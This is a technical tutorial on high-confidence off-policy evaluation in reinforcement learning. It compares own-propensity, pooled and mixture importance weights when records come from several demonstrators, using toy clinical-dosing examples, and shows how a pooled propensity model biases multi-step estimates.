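# Pooled and per-demonstrator propensities in high-confidence off-policy evaluation

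## Testing a new policy on recorded demonstrations

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one way of making decisions would perform, using only records of decisions that somebody else made. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of actions and the rewards that follow from them, and it matters most where a trial run could do harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) gives the example of a sometimes fatal disease. An analysis of past cases suggests a treatment different from the one doctors already use, and somebody has to decide whether to adopt it before any patient has received it. An estimate alone is weak support for that decision because it can be badly wrong. High-confidence off-policy evaluation replaces the estimate with a lower bound on performance that has a stated error rate.

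Suppose a hospital holds the records of several clinicians who adjust a blood-pressure drug in intensive care. Every hour a clinician looks at the patient's readings, which make up the *state* $s$, and takes an *action* $a$, either raising the dose or holding it. A number $r$, the *reward*, scores what happens next. One patient's full sequence of states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory* $\tau$, and the number of decisions in it is the *horizon* $T$. The *return* $G(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward, sometimes with later rewards counting for less. Subtracting the lowest possible total and dividing by the gap between the highest and the lowest puts every return between 0 and 1. This rescaling matters because the lower bounds rely on returns never being negative.

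A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state, written $\pi(a\mid s)$. The *target policy* is the new policy being tested, and its value $V(\pi)$ is the average return it would produce. The *demonstrators* are the people or systems whose decisions were recorded; the literature also calls them loggers or behavior policies. A *propensity* is the demonstrator's probability of choosing the recorded action in the recorded state.

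All of this assumes that future patients resemble past ones. Thomas notes that if a bacterium has become resistant to a treatment since the hospital collected its data, the old records will make that treatment look too good, and the bounds do not account for this.

### Reweighting the records of one known demonstrator

In the simplest case, the records come from a single clinician whose propensities $b(a\mid s)$ are known exactly. They contain too many of the trajectories this demonstrator favours and too few of those the target policy would produce. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) applied importance sampling, an older statistical method, to this problem. The method corrects the imbalance by multiplying each return by the trajectory's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the demonstrator.

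Nobody can compute either probability alone, since both contain the chances that a patient responds to a dose in a particular way. But those unknown chances appear identically above and below the line, and they cancel:

$$w(\tau)=\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_b(\tau)}=\frac{p(s_1)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{p(s_1)\prod_{t}b(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

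The weight $w(\tau)$ is a product of action-probability ratios, one per decision. Multiplying it by the return $G(\tau)$ gives the *importance-weighted return*, and the ordinary estimate of $V(\pi)$ is the average of $w(\tau)G(\tau)$ over the recorded trajectories.

As a simple example, suppose each patient has two dosing decisions and all patients look alike, so there is only one state. The return is 1 if the dose goes up both times and 0 otherwise. The clinician raises the dose with probability 0.2 at each decision, and the target policy would raise it with probability 0.9, so the target's true value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A record with two raises gets the weight (0.9/0.2)² = 20.25, a record with one raise gets 0.5625, and a record with none gets about 0.016. Only 4% of this clinician's patients receive two raises, so the average weighted return is 0.04 × 20.25 = 0.81, which equals the target's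 true value.

The same thing happens in general, and the proof takes two lines:

$$\mathbb{E}_b[w(\tau)G(\tau)]=\sum_{\tau:\,P_b(\tau)>0}P_b(\tau)\,\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_b(\tau)}\,G(\tau)$$

$$=\sum_{\tau:\,P_b(\tau)>0}P_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau)=V(\pi)$$

The final equality requires *coverage*, meaning that the demonstrator must have a positive probability of doing anything the target policy might do. If the clinician never exceeds a certain dose and the target policy sometimes does, the records contain no outcomes for the higher doses, and the corresponding terms are missing from the sum. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that the lower bound remains valid despite this error. Because the missing terms cannot be negative, the average weighted return cannot exceed $V(\pi)$, so a lower bound on that average is also a lower bound on $V(\pi)$.

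### Long trajectories and long tails

An estimator that is right on average can still be far off in most samples. If we draw 25 records from the clinician in the toy case, there is a 36% chance that none contains two raises, and the estimate is then 0. The estimate is 0.81 if one record contains two raises and 1.62 if two records do, even though the return cannot exceed 1.

The example above has only two decisions. Over ten decisions, a record of ten raises would have a weight of 4.5¹⁰, about 3.4 million, and the clinician would produce such a record about once in ten million patients. Because the weight is a product of one ratio per decision, its average square is multiplied by 0.9²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.8 = 4.0625 at every step, while its average stays at 1. The variance of the weight over T decisions is therefore 4.0625ᵀ − 1, which is about 15.5 for two decisions and about 1.2 million for ten.

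The amount of data needed to evaluate a policy can grow exponentially with the horizon, a problem usually called the *curse of horizon*. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives a data requirement for evaluating even one policy that includes a bound on the single-step ratio raised to the power of the horizon. When the target policy is deterministic, the variance is exponential in the horizon even if the demonstrator acts uniformly at random, although such data might seem informative about any policy.

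Weighted returns can be very lopsided in simulations. Thomas and colleagues generated 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 steps in a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The average weighted return was about 0.191 and the largest was around 316, while the largest possible value was about 10⁹·⁴. In one of Thomas's gridworld comparisons, where an agent moves around a 4 × 4 board for at most 100 steps, a single trajectory had a probability of about one half under the target policy and about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ under the demonstrator. That trajectory accounts for more than half of the estimator's expected value, but it never appeared among millions of simulated trajectories, so the estimate stayed far below the true value even though the estimator is unbiased in theory.

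Two modifications soften the problem. *Per-decision importance sampling*, from Precup and colleagues, weights each reward only by the ratios up to the step where it arrives, since a decision in hour nine cannot have affected a reward in hour two:

$$\hat V_{\text{PD}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t^{(i)}\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k^{(i)}\mid s_k^{(i)})}{b(a_k^{(i)}\mid s_k^{(i)})}$$

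Here $n$ is the number of trajectories, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards, and the rewards are scaled so that their total is between 0 and 1. The estimate remains unbiased under coverage. It helps most when much of the reward comes early, and doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, as in the toy case. The ratios still accumulate, and *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) warns that their variance may grow exponentially with the horizon. *Doubly Optimal Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the worst cases as those where the demonstrator seldom takes the actions most likely under the target policy.

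*Self-normalized importance sampling*, which most of the literature calls weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_{i}w(\tau_i)\,G(\tau_i)}{\sum_{i}w(\tau_i)}$$

The self-normalized estimate always stays between 0 and 1. Suppose that of the 25 records, two have two raises, eight have one and fifteen have none. The ordinary estimate is 1.62 and the self-normalized one is about 0.90. However, the self-normalized estimate is biased. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is just the demonstrator's own return. The bias shrinks as data accumulate, provided coverage holds. Without coverage, the estimate can dangerously overstate the target policy's value. In an example from Thomas, the target policy would produce two outcomes equally often, one worth 0 and one worth 1, but the demonstrator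 only ever produces the outcome worth 1. The self-normalized estimate is then 1, while the true value is 0.5.

Precup and colleagues combined the two devices by normalizing the per-decision estimate by one sum over all steps, and stated that the result converges to the true value. Thomas found that it does not. When the demonstrator and the target policy are the same and there is no discounting, the estimate converges to the true value divided by the horizon. Normalizing each time step separately fixes this.

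### A lower bound, and a test built on it

Thomas and colleagues posed the task of high-confidence off-policy evaluation as follows. Given a data set $D$, a target policy $\pi$ and an error rate $\delta$, return a number $L(D)$ such that

$$\Pr\big(L(D)\le V(\pi)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The lower bound exceeds the target policy's true value, $V(\pi)$, with probability at most $\delta$. This probability comes from the random draw of the data, since $V(\pi)$ is fixed, though unknown. With $\delta=0.05$, the procedure run on fresh data gives a number no higher than the true value at least 95% of the time. A researcher who obtains 0.8 should not therefore say that the new policy has a 95% chance of scoring at least 0.8, a misreading Thomas reports meeting repeatedly.

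Since returns are never negative, a procedure that always outputs 0 satisfies the definition, but a useful procedure gives a number as close to $V(\pi)$ as the data allow. Thomas and colleagues obtain theirs by applying a concentration inequality to the importance-weighted returns. Such an inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. Their version requires the weighted returns to be independent and nonnegative, with an expected value no greater than $V(\pi)$. Self-normalized estimates do not always meet the last condition, so Thomas treats bounds built on them as approximate.

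*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns the bound into a decision rule. The user sets $\delta$ and a required level of performance, often the level the demonstrators achieve. The procedure uses one part of the data to pick a single candidate policy and the other part only to compute the candidate's lower bound. It then applies a *safety test*, returning the candidate if the bound reaches the required level. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the clinicians carry on as before.

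The split matters because a search over policies tends to find one that by chance looks better on the data than it is. Even with two bad candidates tested on the same records, each can pass the test with probability $\delta$, so the chance that at least one passes can be as high as $2\delta$.

The procedure is therefore guaranteed to accept a policy below the required level with probability at most $\delta$. This does not mean that a policy that has passed is good with confidence $1-\delta$, a distinction Thomas makes explicitly. If the required level were higher than any policy could reach, every acceptance would be a mistake, and the guarantee would hold only because acceptances were rare. A procedure that rejects every policy also satisfies the guarantee. The test should be judged by both how often it accepts bad policies and how often it rejects good ones, and both rates depend on the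 weights.

### Which probabilities go in the denominator

In the 2015 formulation, every trajectory is labeled with the policy that generated it, including that policy's action probabilities. Data from several policies can therefore be used together in principle. Each trajectory's importance weight has its own source policy's probabilities in the denominator, and under coverage all the weighted returns have the same expected value, $V(\pi)$, although some sources give much longer tails than others. The labels are realistic in the application Thomas and colleagues had in mind, choosing advertisements for website visitors, because a program makes each choice and can log its probability.

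A patient's chart might record that a clinician raised the dose at four o'clock, but it does not record how likely the clinician was to do so. The clinician probably could not give that probability either. Precup and colleagues noted this difficulty in 2000. Their importance-sampling methods require the demonstrator's behavior to be known, to depend only on the current state, and to be given as explicit action probabilities. All three conditions may fail for a complex agent.

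The standard remedy, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions in passing, is to estimate the demonstrator's policy from the same data and use the estimate in place of $b$. Any error in the estimate then enters the product once per decision. If the hospital in the toy case estimates the clinician's probability of raising the dose as 0.15 instead of 0.2, a record with two raises gets a weight of 36, and the expected weighted return becomes 0.04 × 36 = 1.44. Adding more patients doesn't correct this, because the average converges to 1.44. The guarantee no longer holds, because it requires the expected value to be at most $V(\pi)$, and 1.44 is higher.

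When there are several demonstrators, an evaluator must first decide what the estimate should represent. Suppose the toy case has a second clinician, with as many patients as the first, who raises the dose with probability 0.8 at each decision. The probability of two raises in a row is 0.04 under the first clinician and 0.64 under the second, while half of all decisions in the combined records are expected to be raises. The denominator used to weight a chart with two raises could describe the clinician who wrote it or both clinicians together. If it describes both, the evaluator must also decide how to combine them.

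## Three choices for the probability in the denominator

A small example shows how much the possible denominators differ. It has one state, and every trajectory has two steps. At each step the demonstrator picks L, for a reward of 0.25, or R, for a reward of 0.30. Demonstrator A picks L with probability 0.9, demonstrator B picks it with probability 0.1, and each contributes half of the data. A's average return is 0.51 and B's is 0.59, for an overall average of 0.55. The target policy always picks L, so its true value is 0.50. This is slightly worse than the demonstrators' average, so a safety test with a required level of 0.55 should reject the policy.

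Because the target never picks R, any trajectory containing an R has weight zero under every method. The trajectory LL has probability 1 under the target, so its weight is 1 divided by the probability the evaluator puts in the denominator.

### The three weights

Suppose there are $K$ demonstrators. Demonstrator $k$ has propensities $b_k(a\mid s)$ and contributed $n_k$ of the $n$ trajectories, a share of $\rho_k=n_k/n$.

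The *own-propensity weight* divides by the probabilities of the demonstrator who produced the trajectory. For a trajectory from demonstrator $k$ it is

$$w_{\text{own}}(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b_k(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

If two LL records differ only in the name attached to them, the one from A gets a weight of 1/0.81, about 1.23, and the one from B gets 1/0.01, or 100.

The *pooled weight* comes from a single model of action given state, fitted to everybody's decisions with the names removed:

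$$w_{\text{pool}}(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\bar b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \bar b(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_k\rho_k\,d_k(s)\,b_k(a\mid s)}{\sum_k\rho_k\,d_k(s)}$$

A sufficiently flexible model converges to $\bar b$ as data accumulate. In the expression for $\bar b$, $d_k(s)$ is the average number of times a trajectory from demonstrator $k$ visits state $s$, so a demonstrator who visits a state often has more influence on the model there. In the example, both demonstrators visit the only state twice per trajectory, so the model's probability of L is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. Its probability of LL is 0.5² = 0.25, which gives LL a weight of 1/0.25 = 4.

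The *mixture weight* averages too, but it averages the probabilities of whole trajectories:

$$w_{\text{mix}}(\tau)=\frac{\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\prod_{t=1}^{T}b_k(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The probabilities of the patient's responses cancel, as they did with one demonstrator, provided all the demonstrators see the same mix of cases. The average probability of LL is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, so LL has a weight of about 2.44.

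| Weight | Denominator for LL | Weight of LL |
|---|---|---|
| Own-propensity, record from A | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1.23 |
| Own-propensity, record from B | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 100 |
| Pooled | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 4 |
| Mixture | (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41 | 2.44 |

### Names in the literature

Much of the work on data from several demonstrators concerns single decisions, such as which advertisement to show a visitor. Researchers call this setting a contextual bandit, and they call reweighting by propensities *inverse propensity scoring*, or IPS. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) compares three versions, including naive IPS and balanced IPS. *Naive IPS* averages the rewards after multiplying each by its own-propensity weight. *Balanced IPS* uses the mixture weight for a single decision, which divides by the demonstrators'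 average propensity, weighted by how much data each contributed. *A comparative study of counterfactual estimators* (Nedelec, Le Roux and Perchet, 2017) calls balanced IPS *fused importance sampling*.

Agarwal's *weighted IPS* keeps the own-propensity weights but changes how much each demonstrator's records count. If $\hat V_k$ is the estimate from demonstrator $k$'s records alone and $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of one of that demonstrator's importance-weighted returns, the combined estimate is

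$$\hat V_{\text{PW}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\hat V_k,\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{n_k/\sigma_k^2}{\sum_{j}n_j/\sigma_j^2}$$

*Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (Kallus, Saito and Uehara, 2020) calls this a precision-weighted average. *Precision weighting* is a clearer name than "weighted IPS", which is easy to confuse with weighted importance sampling, the self-normalized estimate. In practice the variances are unknown, so the evaluator also has to estimate them from the data.

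Naive, balanced and weighted IPS are still the standard baselines. *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (Huh and Seo, 2026) compares its own estimator with all three. The pooled model has no separate name among these, probably because for single decisions it usually estimates the same quantity as balanced IPS.

### Multiple importance sampling

The mixture weight comes from computer graphics. To work out how a glossy surface looks under a lamp, a program estimates the total light arriving from many directions by sampling. It can sample the directions in which the surface reflects most strongly, or points on the lamp. *Multiple Importance Sampling* (Veach, 1997) shows that sampling by reflection works far better for a polished surface and a large lamp, while sampling the lamp works far better for a dull surface and a small lamp. *Optimally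 Combining Sampling Techniques for Monte Carlo Rendering* (Veach and Guibas, 1995) proposed drawing samples from several such distributions and combining them without introducing bias. Film studios adopted the method, and it was among the contributions for which Veach received a technical Oscar in 2014, according to *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014).

In off-policy evaluation, the demonstrators take the place of the sampling techniques. Write $P_k(\tau)$ for the probability of a trajectory under demonstrator $k$, and $\tau_{ki}$ for the $i$-th trajectory from that demonstrator. The general estimator multiplies each own-propensity term by a *combining weight* $\omega_k(\tau)$, which can depend on the trajectory as well as on the demonstrator:

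$$\hat V_\omega=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\omega_k(\tau_{ki})\,\frac{P_\pi(\tau_{ki})}{P_k(\tau_{ki})}\,G(\tau_{ki})$$

Two conditions make the estimate unbiased. The combining weights must sum to 1 at every trajectory that contributes to the target's value, and $\omega_k(\tau)$ must be 0 wherever demonstrator $k$ could not have produced $\tau$. Huh and Seo call these conditions normalization and dominance. The proof is short, because each $P_k$ cancels when we take the expected value:

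$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_\omega]=\sum_{k}\sum_{\tau}P_k(\tau)\,\omega_k(\tau)\,\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_k(\tau)}\,G(\tau)=\sum_{\tau}P_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau)\sum_k\omega_k(\tau)=V(\pi)$$

The combining weights need to sum to 1 separately for each trajectory, so they can favour A for some trajectories and B for others. But naive IPS uses the constant $\omega_k=\rho_k$ for every trajectory, and precision weighting uses the constant $\omega_k=\lambda_k$.

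Veach and Guibas's main proposal, the *balance heuristic*, gives each demonstrator a share in proportion to how likely that demonstrator was to produce the trajectory:

$$\omega_k(\tau)=\frac{n_kP_k(\tau)}{\sum_j n_jP_j(\tau)}$$

Substituting this into the general estimator removes $P_k$ from the denominator and leaves the average of $w_{\text{mix}}(\tau)G(\tau)$ over all records. In the example, A's share of LL is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988, and B's is about 0.012. Multiplying these shares by the own-propensity weights of 1.23 and 100 gives 1.22 in both cases. Since each demonstrator has half the data, dividing by $n_k$ instead of $n$ doubles this to 2.44. The name refers to the fact that a trajectory gets the same weight whichever demonstrator produced it.

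With 100 trajectories from each demonstrator, we expect about 81 LLs from A and one from B. Own-propensity weights give B's single record as much weight as A's 81 records combined, while mixture weights give each of the 82 records the same weight.

Owen and Zhou (2000), in *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling*, added control variates to the method. These are terms with a known average that an evaluator subtracts to cancel some of the noise. As He and Owen explain, this guarantees that the combined estimate is essentially no worse than one that used only the samples from the best source, even if nobody knows which source that is.

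The pooled model does not belong to this family. Dividing by its probability $P_{\text{pool}}(\tau)$ is equivalent to using combining weights $\rho_kP_k(\tau)/P_{\text{pool}}(\tau)$, which for LL sum to 0.41/0.25 = 1.64 instead of 1. The estimate for the example's target therefore converges to 0.82, although the true value is 0.50 and no trajectory can return more than 0.60.

### What the average describes

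The mixture weight is correct even if nobody picked a demonstrator at random. Hospitals usually have a set number of charts from each clinician, a design called *fixed allocation* or stratified sampling. Kallus and colleagues point out that the averaged policy describes someone who first chooses a demonstrator at random and then acts as that demonstrator would, which is not how such data arise. But if we pick one record at random from the finished data set, the probability that it is $\tau$ is still exactly the denominator of the mixture weight. *Generalized Multiple Importance Sampling* (Elvira, Martino and colleagues, 2015) builds a framework on this fact. It covers sources chosen at random with replacement, at random without replacement, or in a fixed sequence, and in all three cases a randomly picked sample follows the mixture.

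With own-propensity weights, A's records and B's records each have an average weighted return of 0.50 in the long run, so either set alone could be used for the estimate. With mixture weights, A's records average 0.81 × 2.44 × 0.50, or about 0.988, and B's average about 0.012, so only the two sets together give 0.50. An evaluator who computes mixture weights for the full data set and then drops B's records without recomputing the weights will get nearly twice the right answer.

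### From one decision to several

For a single decision, the pooled and mixture weights are equal whenever the demonstrators see the same mix of cases. Then $d_k(s)$ is the same for every demonstrator, and the pooled model converges to $\sum_k\rho_k b_k(a\mid s)$, which is also the mixture's denominator. In this case, pooling and averaging are just two ways to estimate the same quantity. If the example had only one step, L would get a weight of 2 either way.

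Over several steps the denominators are generally different:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k}\rho_k\,b_k(a_t\mid s_t)\;\neq\;\sum_{k}\rho_k\prod_{t=1}^{T}b_k(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The left side is the pooled model, which averages the demonstrators' probabilities and then multiplies, as if a new demonstrator might take over at every step. The right side assumes that one demonstrator makes all the decisions in a trajectory. For LL, the left side is 0.5² = 0.25 and the right side is 0.41. The gap of 0.16 is the variance of the demonstrators' probabilities of picking L, since 0.9 and 0.1 are each 0.4 from their average and 0.4² = 0.16. The two sides are equal if the demonstrators all behave alike or differ at only one step.

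The full set of trajectories shows what the pooled model gets wrong:

| Trajectory | Return | Probability under A | Probability under B | Average | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| LR | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| RL | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| RR | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The pooled model correctly estimates that half of all decisions are L, but it misestimates how often one L follows another. A record that begins with L comes from A with probability 0.9, so the next action is L with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Multiplying the first step's 0.5 by 0.82 gives 0.41, the mixture's denominator. Given enough data, a pooled model could learn this and produce the mixture weight without demonstrator labels if its input were the whole history of states and actions, but not if its input were only the current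 state.

This makes it risky to extend the balanced IPS formula from single decisions to sequences. Applying it at each step and multiplying the results gives the pooled weight, even if the evaluator knows every demonstrator's propensities exactly. For sequences, the evaluator has to average the densities of whole trajectories. Azize and Gaizi (2021), in *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*, do this in a method that improves a policy while it is in use. They treat each policy tried so far as a separate demonstrator with one trajectory, put the average of all their trajectory densities in the denominator, and cap large weights. Their algorithm runs a new policy only if a lower bound on its cumulative performance stays close enough to that of an existing baseline, and otherwise runs the baseline.

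### Coverage with several demonstrators

The choice of denominator also determines which target policies the data can evaluate. Own-propensity weights, whether in a plain or a precision-weighted average, require every demonstrator to have a positive probability of doing anything the target might do. Kallus and colleagues call this condition *whole weak overlap*. Mixture weights require only that the demonstrators' average probability be positive, a strictly weaker condition they call *weak overlap*.

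Suppose there are two equally common types of patient, and each patient needs a single decision. Demonstrator A always chooses L, demonstrator B always chooses R, and each has treated half of the patients. The target policy chooses L for type 1 and R for type 2. Let $V_1$ be the average return of L for type 1 and $V_2$ the average return of R for type 2. The target policy's true value is then $(V_1+V_2)/2$.

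With own-propensity weights, A's records of type 1 patients get a weight of 1. A's records of type 2 patients get a weight of 0, because the target would not have played L for them. A's average is therefore $V_1/2$. By the same reasoning, B's is $V_2/2$, and the overall average is $(V_1+V_2)/4$, half the true value. Precision weighting cannot repair this, because it multiplies all of a demonstrator's records by the same constant, regardless of patient type.

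Mixture weights recover the whole value. L and R each have an average probability of 0.5 for either type, so each record that agrees with the target gets a weight of 2, and the average becomes $(V_1+V_2)/2$. Only A could have produced the records of L for type 1, so A's combining weight there has to be 1 and B's has to be 0. Naive IPS assigns 0.5 to both.

With own-propensity weights, the lower bound remains valid despite the missing coverage, as it did with one demonstrator. But the safety test will then tend to reject this target even if it is much better than both demonstrators, and collecting more charts of the same kind will not help.

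The mixture's advantage shrinks when a trajectory combines decisions from several demonstrators. Suppose each patient is in condition 1 at the first step and condition 2 at the second, and the target plays L and then R. A produces only LL and B produces only RR. Neither ever produces LR, so its average probability is zero. All the recorded trajectories have weight zero, and the estimate is 0 however well the target would do. Mixture coverage requires at least one demonstrator who could have made every decision in the trajectory. Applying the mixture separately to each prefix of the trajectory, as in per-decision importance sampling, recovers the reward from the first step but not from the second.

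A pooled model can hide this gap. It gives each action a probability of 0.5 in both conditions, so LR has a probability of 0.25, and a check that every denominator is positive will pass. But there are still no records of LR to weight, and the pooled estimate is also 0.

The same problem is milder when the demonstrators are less extreme. In the running example, suppose the state includes the step number and a target plays L and then R. The probability of LR is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 under B, so the average is also 0.09. The own-propensity and mixture weights are both about 11.1, so averaging does not reduce the weight. Mixtures help most when the target resembles one demonstrator throughout a trajectory, even if that demonstrator differs between patients.

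### Labels and models

The pooled weight requires the least information. It uses one fitted model and no record of who made each decision, so it may be the only option if a hospital has removed clinicians' names from its charts.

Own-propensity weights require a label identifying the demonstrator of each trajectory, and that demonstrator's probabilities for the actions in it. The evaluator does not need to know how one demonstrator would have treated another's patient.

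Mixture weights require a probability from every demonstrator's model for every trajectory, including those that other demonstrators produced. With 12 clinicians and 1,000 patients who each require ten decisions, own-propensity weights need 10,000 action probabilities and mixture weights need 120,000. The computation is rarely an obstacle, and Veach found the extra computation insignificant in rendering. Agarwal and colleagues call it a very mild assumption that all these probabilities are available, because a company that designed its earlier advertising systems can keep the code and rerun it on any input.

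A hospital cannot observe how a clinician would have treated another clinician's patients. It has to fit a separate model to each clinician's charts, which requires labels identifying the clinician, and then apply that model to patients the clinician never treated. Once the models are fitted, the mixture weight for a trajectory doesn't depend on who produced it. The evaluator needs only the models and each clinician's share of the data, so it can still use an unsigned chart.

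## Bias of a single pooled model over several steps

A pooled model can be right about every single decision and still give a wrong value for the target policy. In the running example, pooled weights put the always-L target at 0.82, although its true value is 0.50. Four premises lead to this figure:

1. Half of all recorded decisions are L, so a perfectly fitted pooled model gives L a probability of 0.5.
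2. The denominator for a trajectory is the product of the model's probabilities, so each LL record gets a weight of 4.
3. A single demonstrator makes both decisions in a trajectory, so in the long run LL makes up 41% of the records.
4. Every other trajectory has weight zero, so the estimate converges to the frequency of LL times its weight times its return.

The result is 0.41 × 4 × 0.50 = 0.82. More data do not help, because they only bring the fitted probability closer to 0.5 and the share of LL closer to 0.41. Fitting the model to few records adds separate errors.

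An evaluator might notice that 0.82 is higher than any possible return. The error is harder to spot when the demonstrators disagree less. If A played L with probability 0.7 and B played it with probability 0.3, LL would make up 29% of the records and the estimate would converge to 0.58. That value is possible and exceeds the demonstrators' average of 0.55, so a policy slightly worse than the demonstrators would appear slightly better.

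Per-decision weighting removes part of the error. The first reward is weighted by only one ratio, and its expected contribution is 0.5 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.25, which is correct. The second reward is still weighted by the product of two ratios and contributes 0.41 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.41 instead of 0.25, so the total is 0.66 instead of 0.5.

The same calculation works for any target and any number of steps, as long as the demonstrators see the same mix of cases. Write $P_{\text{mix}}(\tau)$ for the demonstrators' average probability of a trajectory and $P_{\text{pool}}(\tau)$ for its probability under the pooled model. Then

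$$\mathbb{E}[w_{\text{pool}}G]=\sum_\tau P_{\text{mix}}(\tau)\,\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_{\text{pool}}(\tau)}\,G(\tau)=\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,\kappa(\tau)\,G(\tau)$$

$$\kappa(\tau)=\frac{P_{\text{mix}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{pool}}(\tau)}=\frac{\sum_k\rho_k\prod_t b_k(a_t\mid s_t)}{\prod_t\bar b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The factor $\kappa(\tau)$ is the number of times the estimate counts a trajectory that it should count once. In the example, $\kappa(\tau)$ is 1.64 for LL and RR, and 0.36 for LR and RL.

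### Which way the error goes, and how fast it grows

With two steps and one state, the gap between the true frequency of a pair of actions and the pooled model's figure is a covariance across demonstrators:

$$\sum_k\rho_k\,b_k(a_1)\,b_k(a_2)-\bar b(a_1)\,\bar b(a_2)=\operatorname{Cov}_k\big(b_k(a_1),\,b_k(a_2)\big)$$

A demonstrator who is likely to play L at the first step is also likely to play L at the second, so the covariance is +0.16 for LL and −0.16 for L followed by R. The pooled denominator is too small when the covariance is positive and too large when it is negative.

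The estimate is too high by 64% for a target that acts like one demonstrator throughout. For a target that plays L and then R it is too low by 64%: it converges to 0.09 × 4 × 0.55, or about 0.20, when the true value is 0.55. (The state has to include the step number for this target to be possible, which doesn't change the pooled model's probabilities.)

Overestimates are worse than underestimates because they can invalidate the lower bound, while underestimates make the safety test stricter than necessary. Overestimates occur for target policies that resemble one of the demonstrators. Such targets are probably common in practice, since imitating the best clinician is an obvious way to propose a new policy.

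Both errors compound with the horizon. For the always-L target over $T$ steps, the mean pooled weight is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\left(0.9^T+0.1^T\right)}{0.5^T}=\tfrac12\left(1.8^T+0.2^T\right)$$

The correct mean weight is 1. The table shows the mean weight at several horizons for a target that always plays L and for one that alternates between L and R. It also shows the always-L mean for two demonstrators who play L with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

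| Steps | Always L (0.9 and 0.1) | Alternating L and R (0.9 and 0.1) | Always L (0.6 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 0.36 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 0.13 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 179 | 0.006 | 3.15 |

After a few consecutive Ls, a record almost certainly comes from A, who plays L again with probability 0.9. The pooled model still assigns L a probability of 0.5, so each further step multiplies the weight's mean by about 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. When demonstrators differ only a little, the mean can be within a few percent of the correct value after two decisions and off by a factor of three after ten. If the target repeats one action in one state, the mean is never too low, however many demonstrators there are, because the average of $T$-th powers is at least the $T$-th power of the average.

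### When the bias disappears

The pooled estimate is unbiased for every target and every return if $\kappa(\tau)=1$ for all trajectories. As the previous section showed, this holds for single decisions when all demonstrators see the same mix of cases, and for demonstrators who behave identically.

It also holds if the probability that a record comes from demonstrator $k$ is the same given the whole history as given the current state alone. Suppose L means raising the dose, and the state includes the current dose and the hour. The dose then shows how many times the clinician has chosen L so far. In the running example, nothing else in the record helps to identify the clinician, since each L multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine and each R divides them by nine. A pooled model with the dose and the hour among its inputs would therefore have no bias. If the clinicians' propensities also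 depended on something else, such as the patient's kidney function, the number of raises would no longer be enough, because a raise for one patient could be stronger evidence of who the clinician is than a raise for another.

The third premise can also fail in a way that makes the pooled model correct. If a ward assigned a clinician at random for every decision, LL would have a probability of 0.25. The bias arises when one person stays in charge for a whole trajectory. In real charts, a shift often covers several decisions but not the whole trajectory, and then neither the pooled product nor the average over whole trajectories is exactly right. If clinicians are assigned to shifts at random, an evaluator would have to average over demonstrators within each shift and multiply across shifts.

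### The mean weight as a check

If the recorded propensities are correct, the expected importance weight is 1 for any new policy. This follows from the unbiasedness proof with every return set to 1. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) uses this fact to look for errors in the propensities in logged advertising data.

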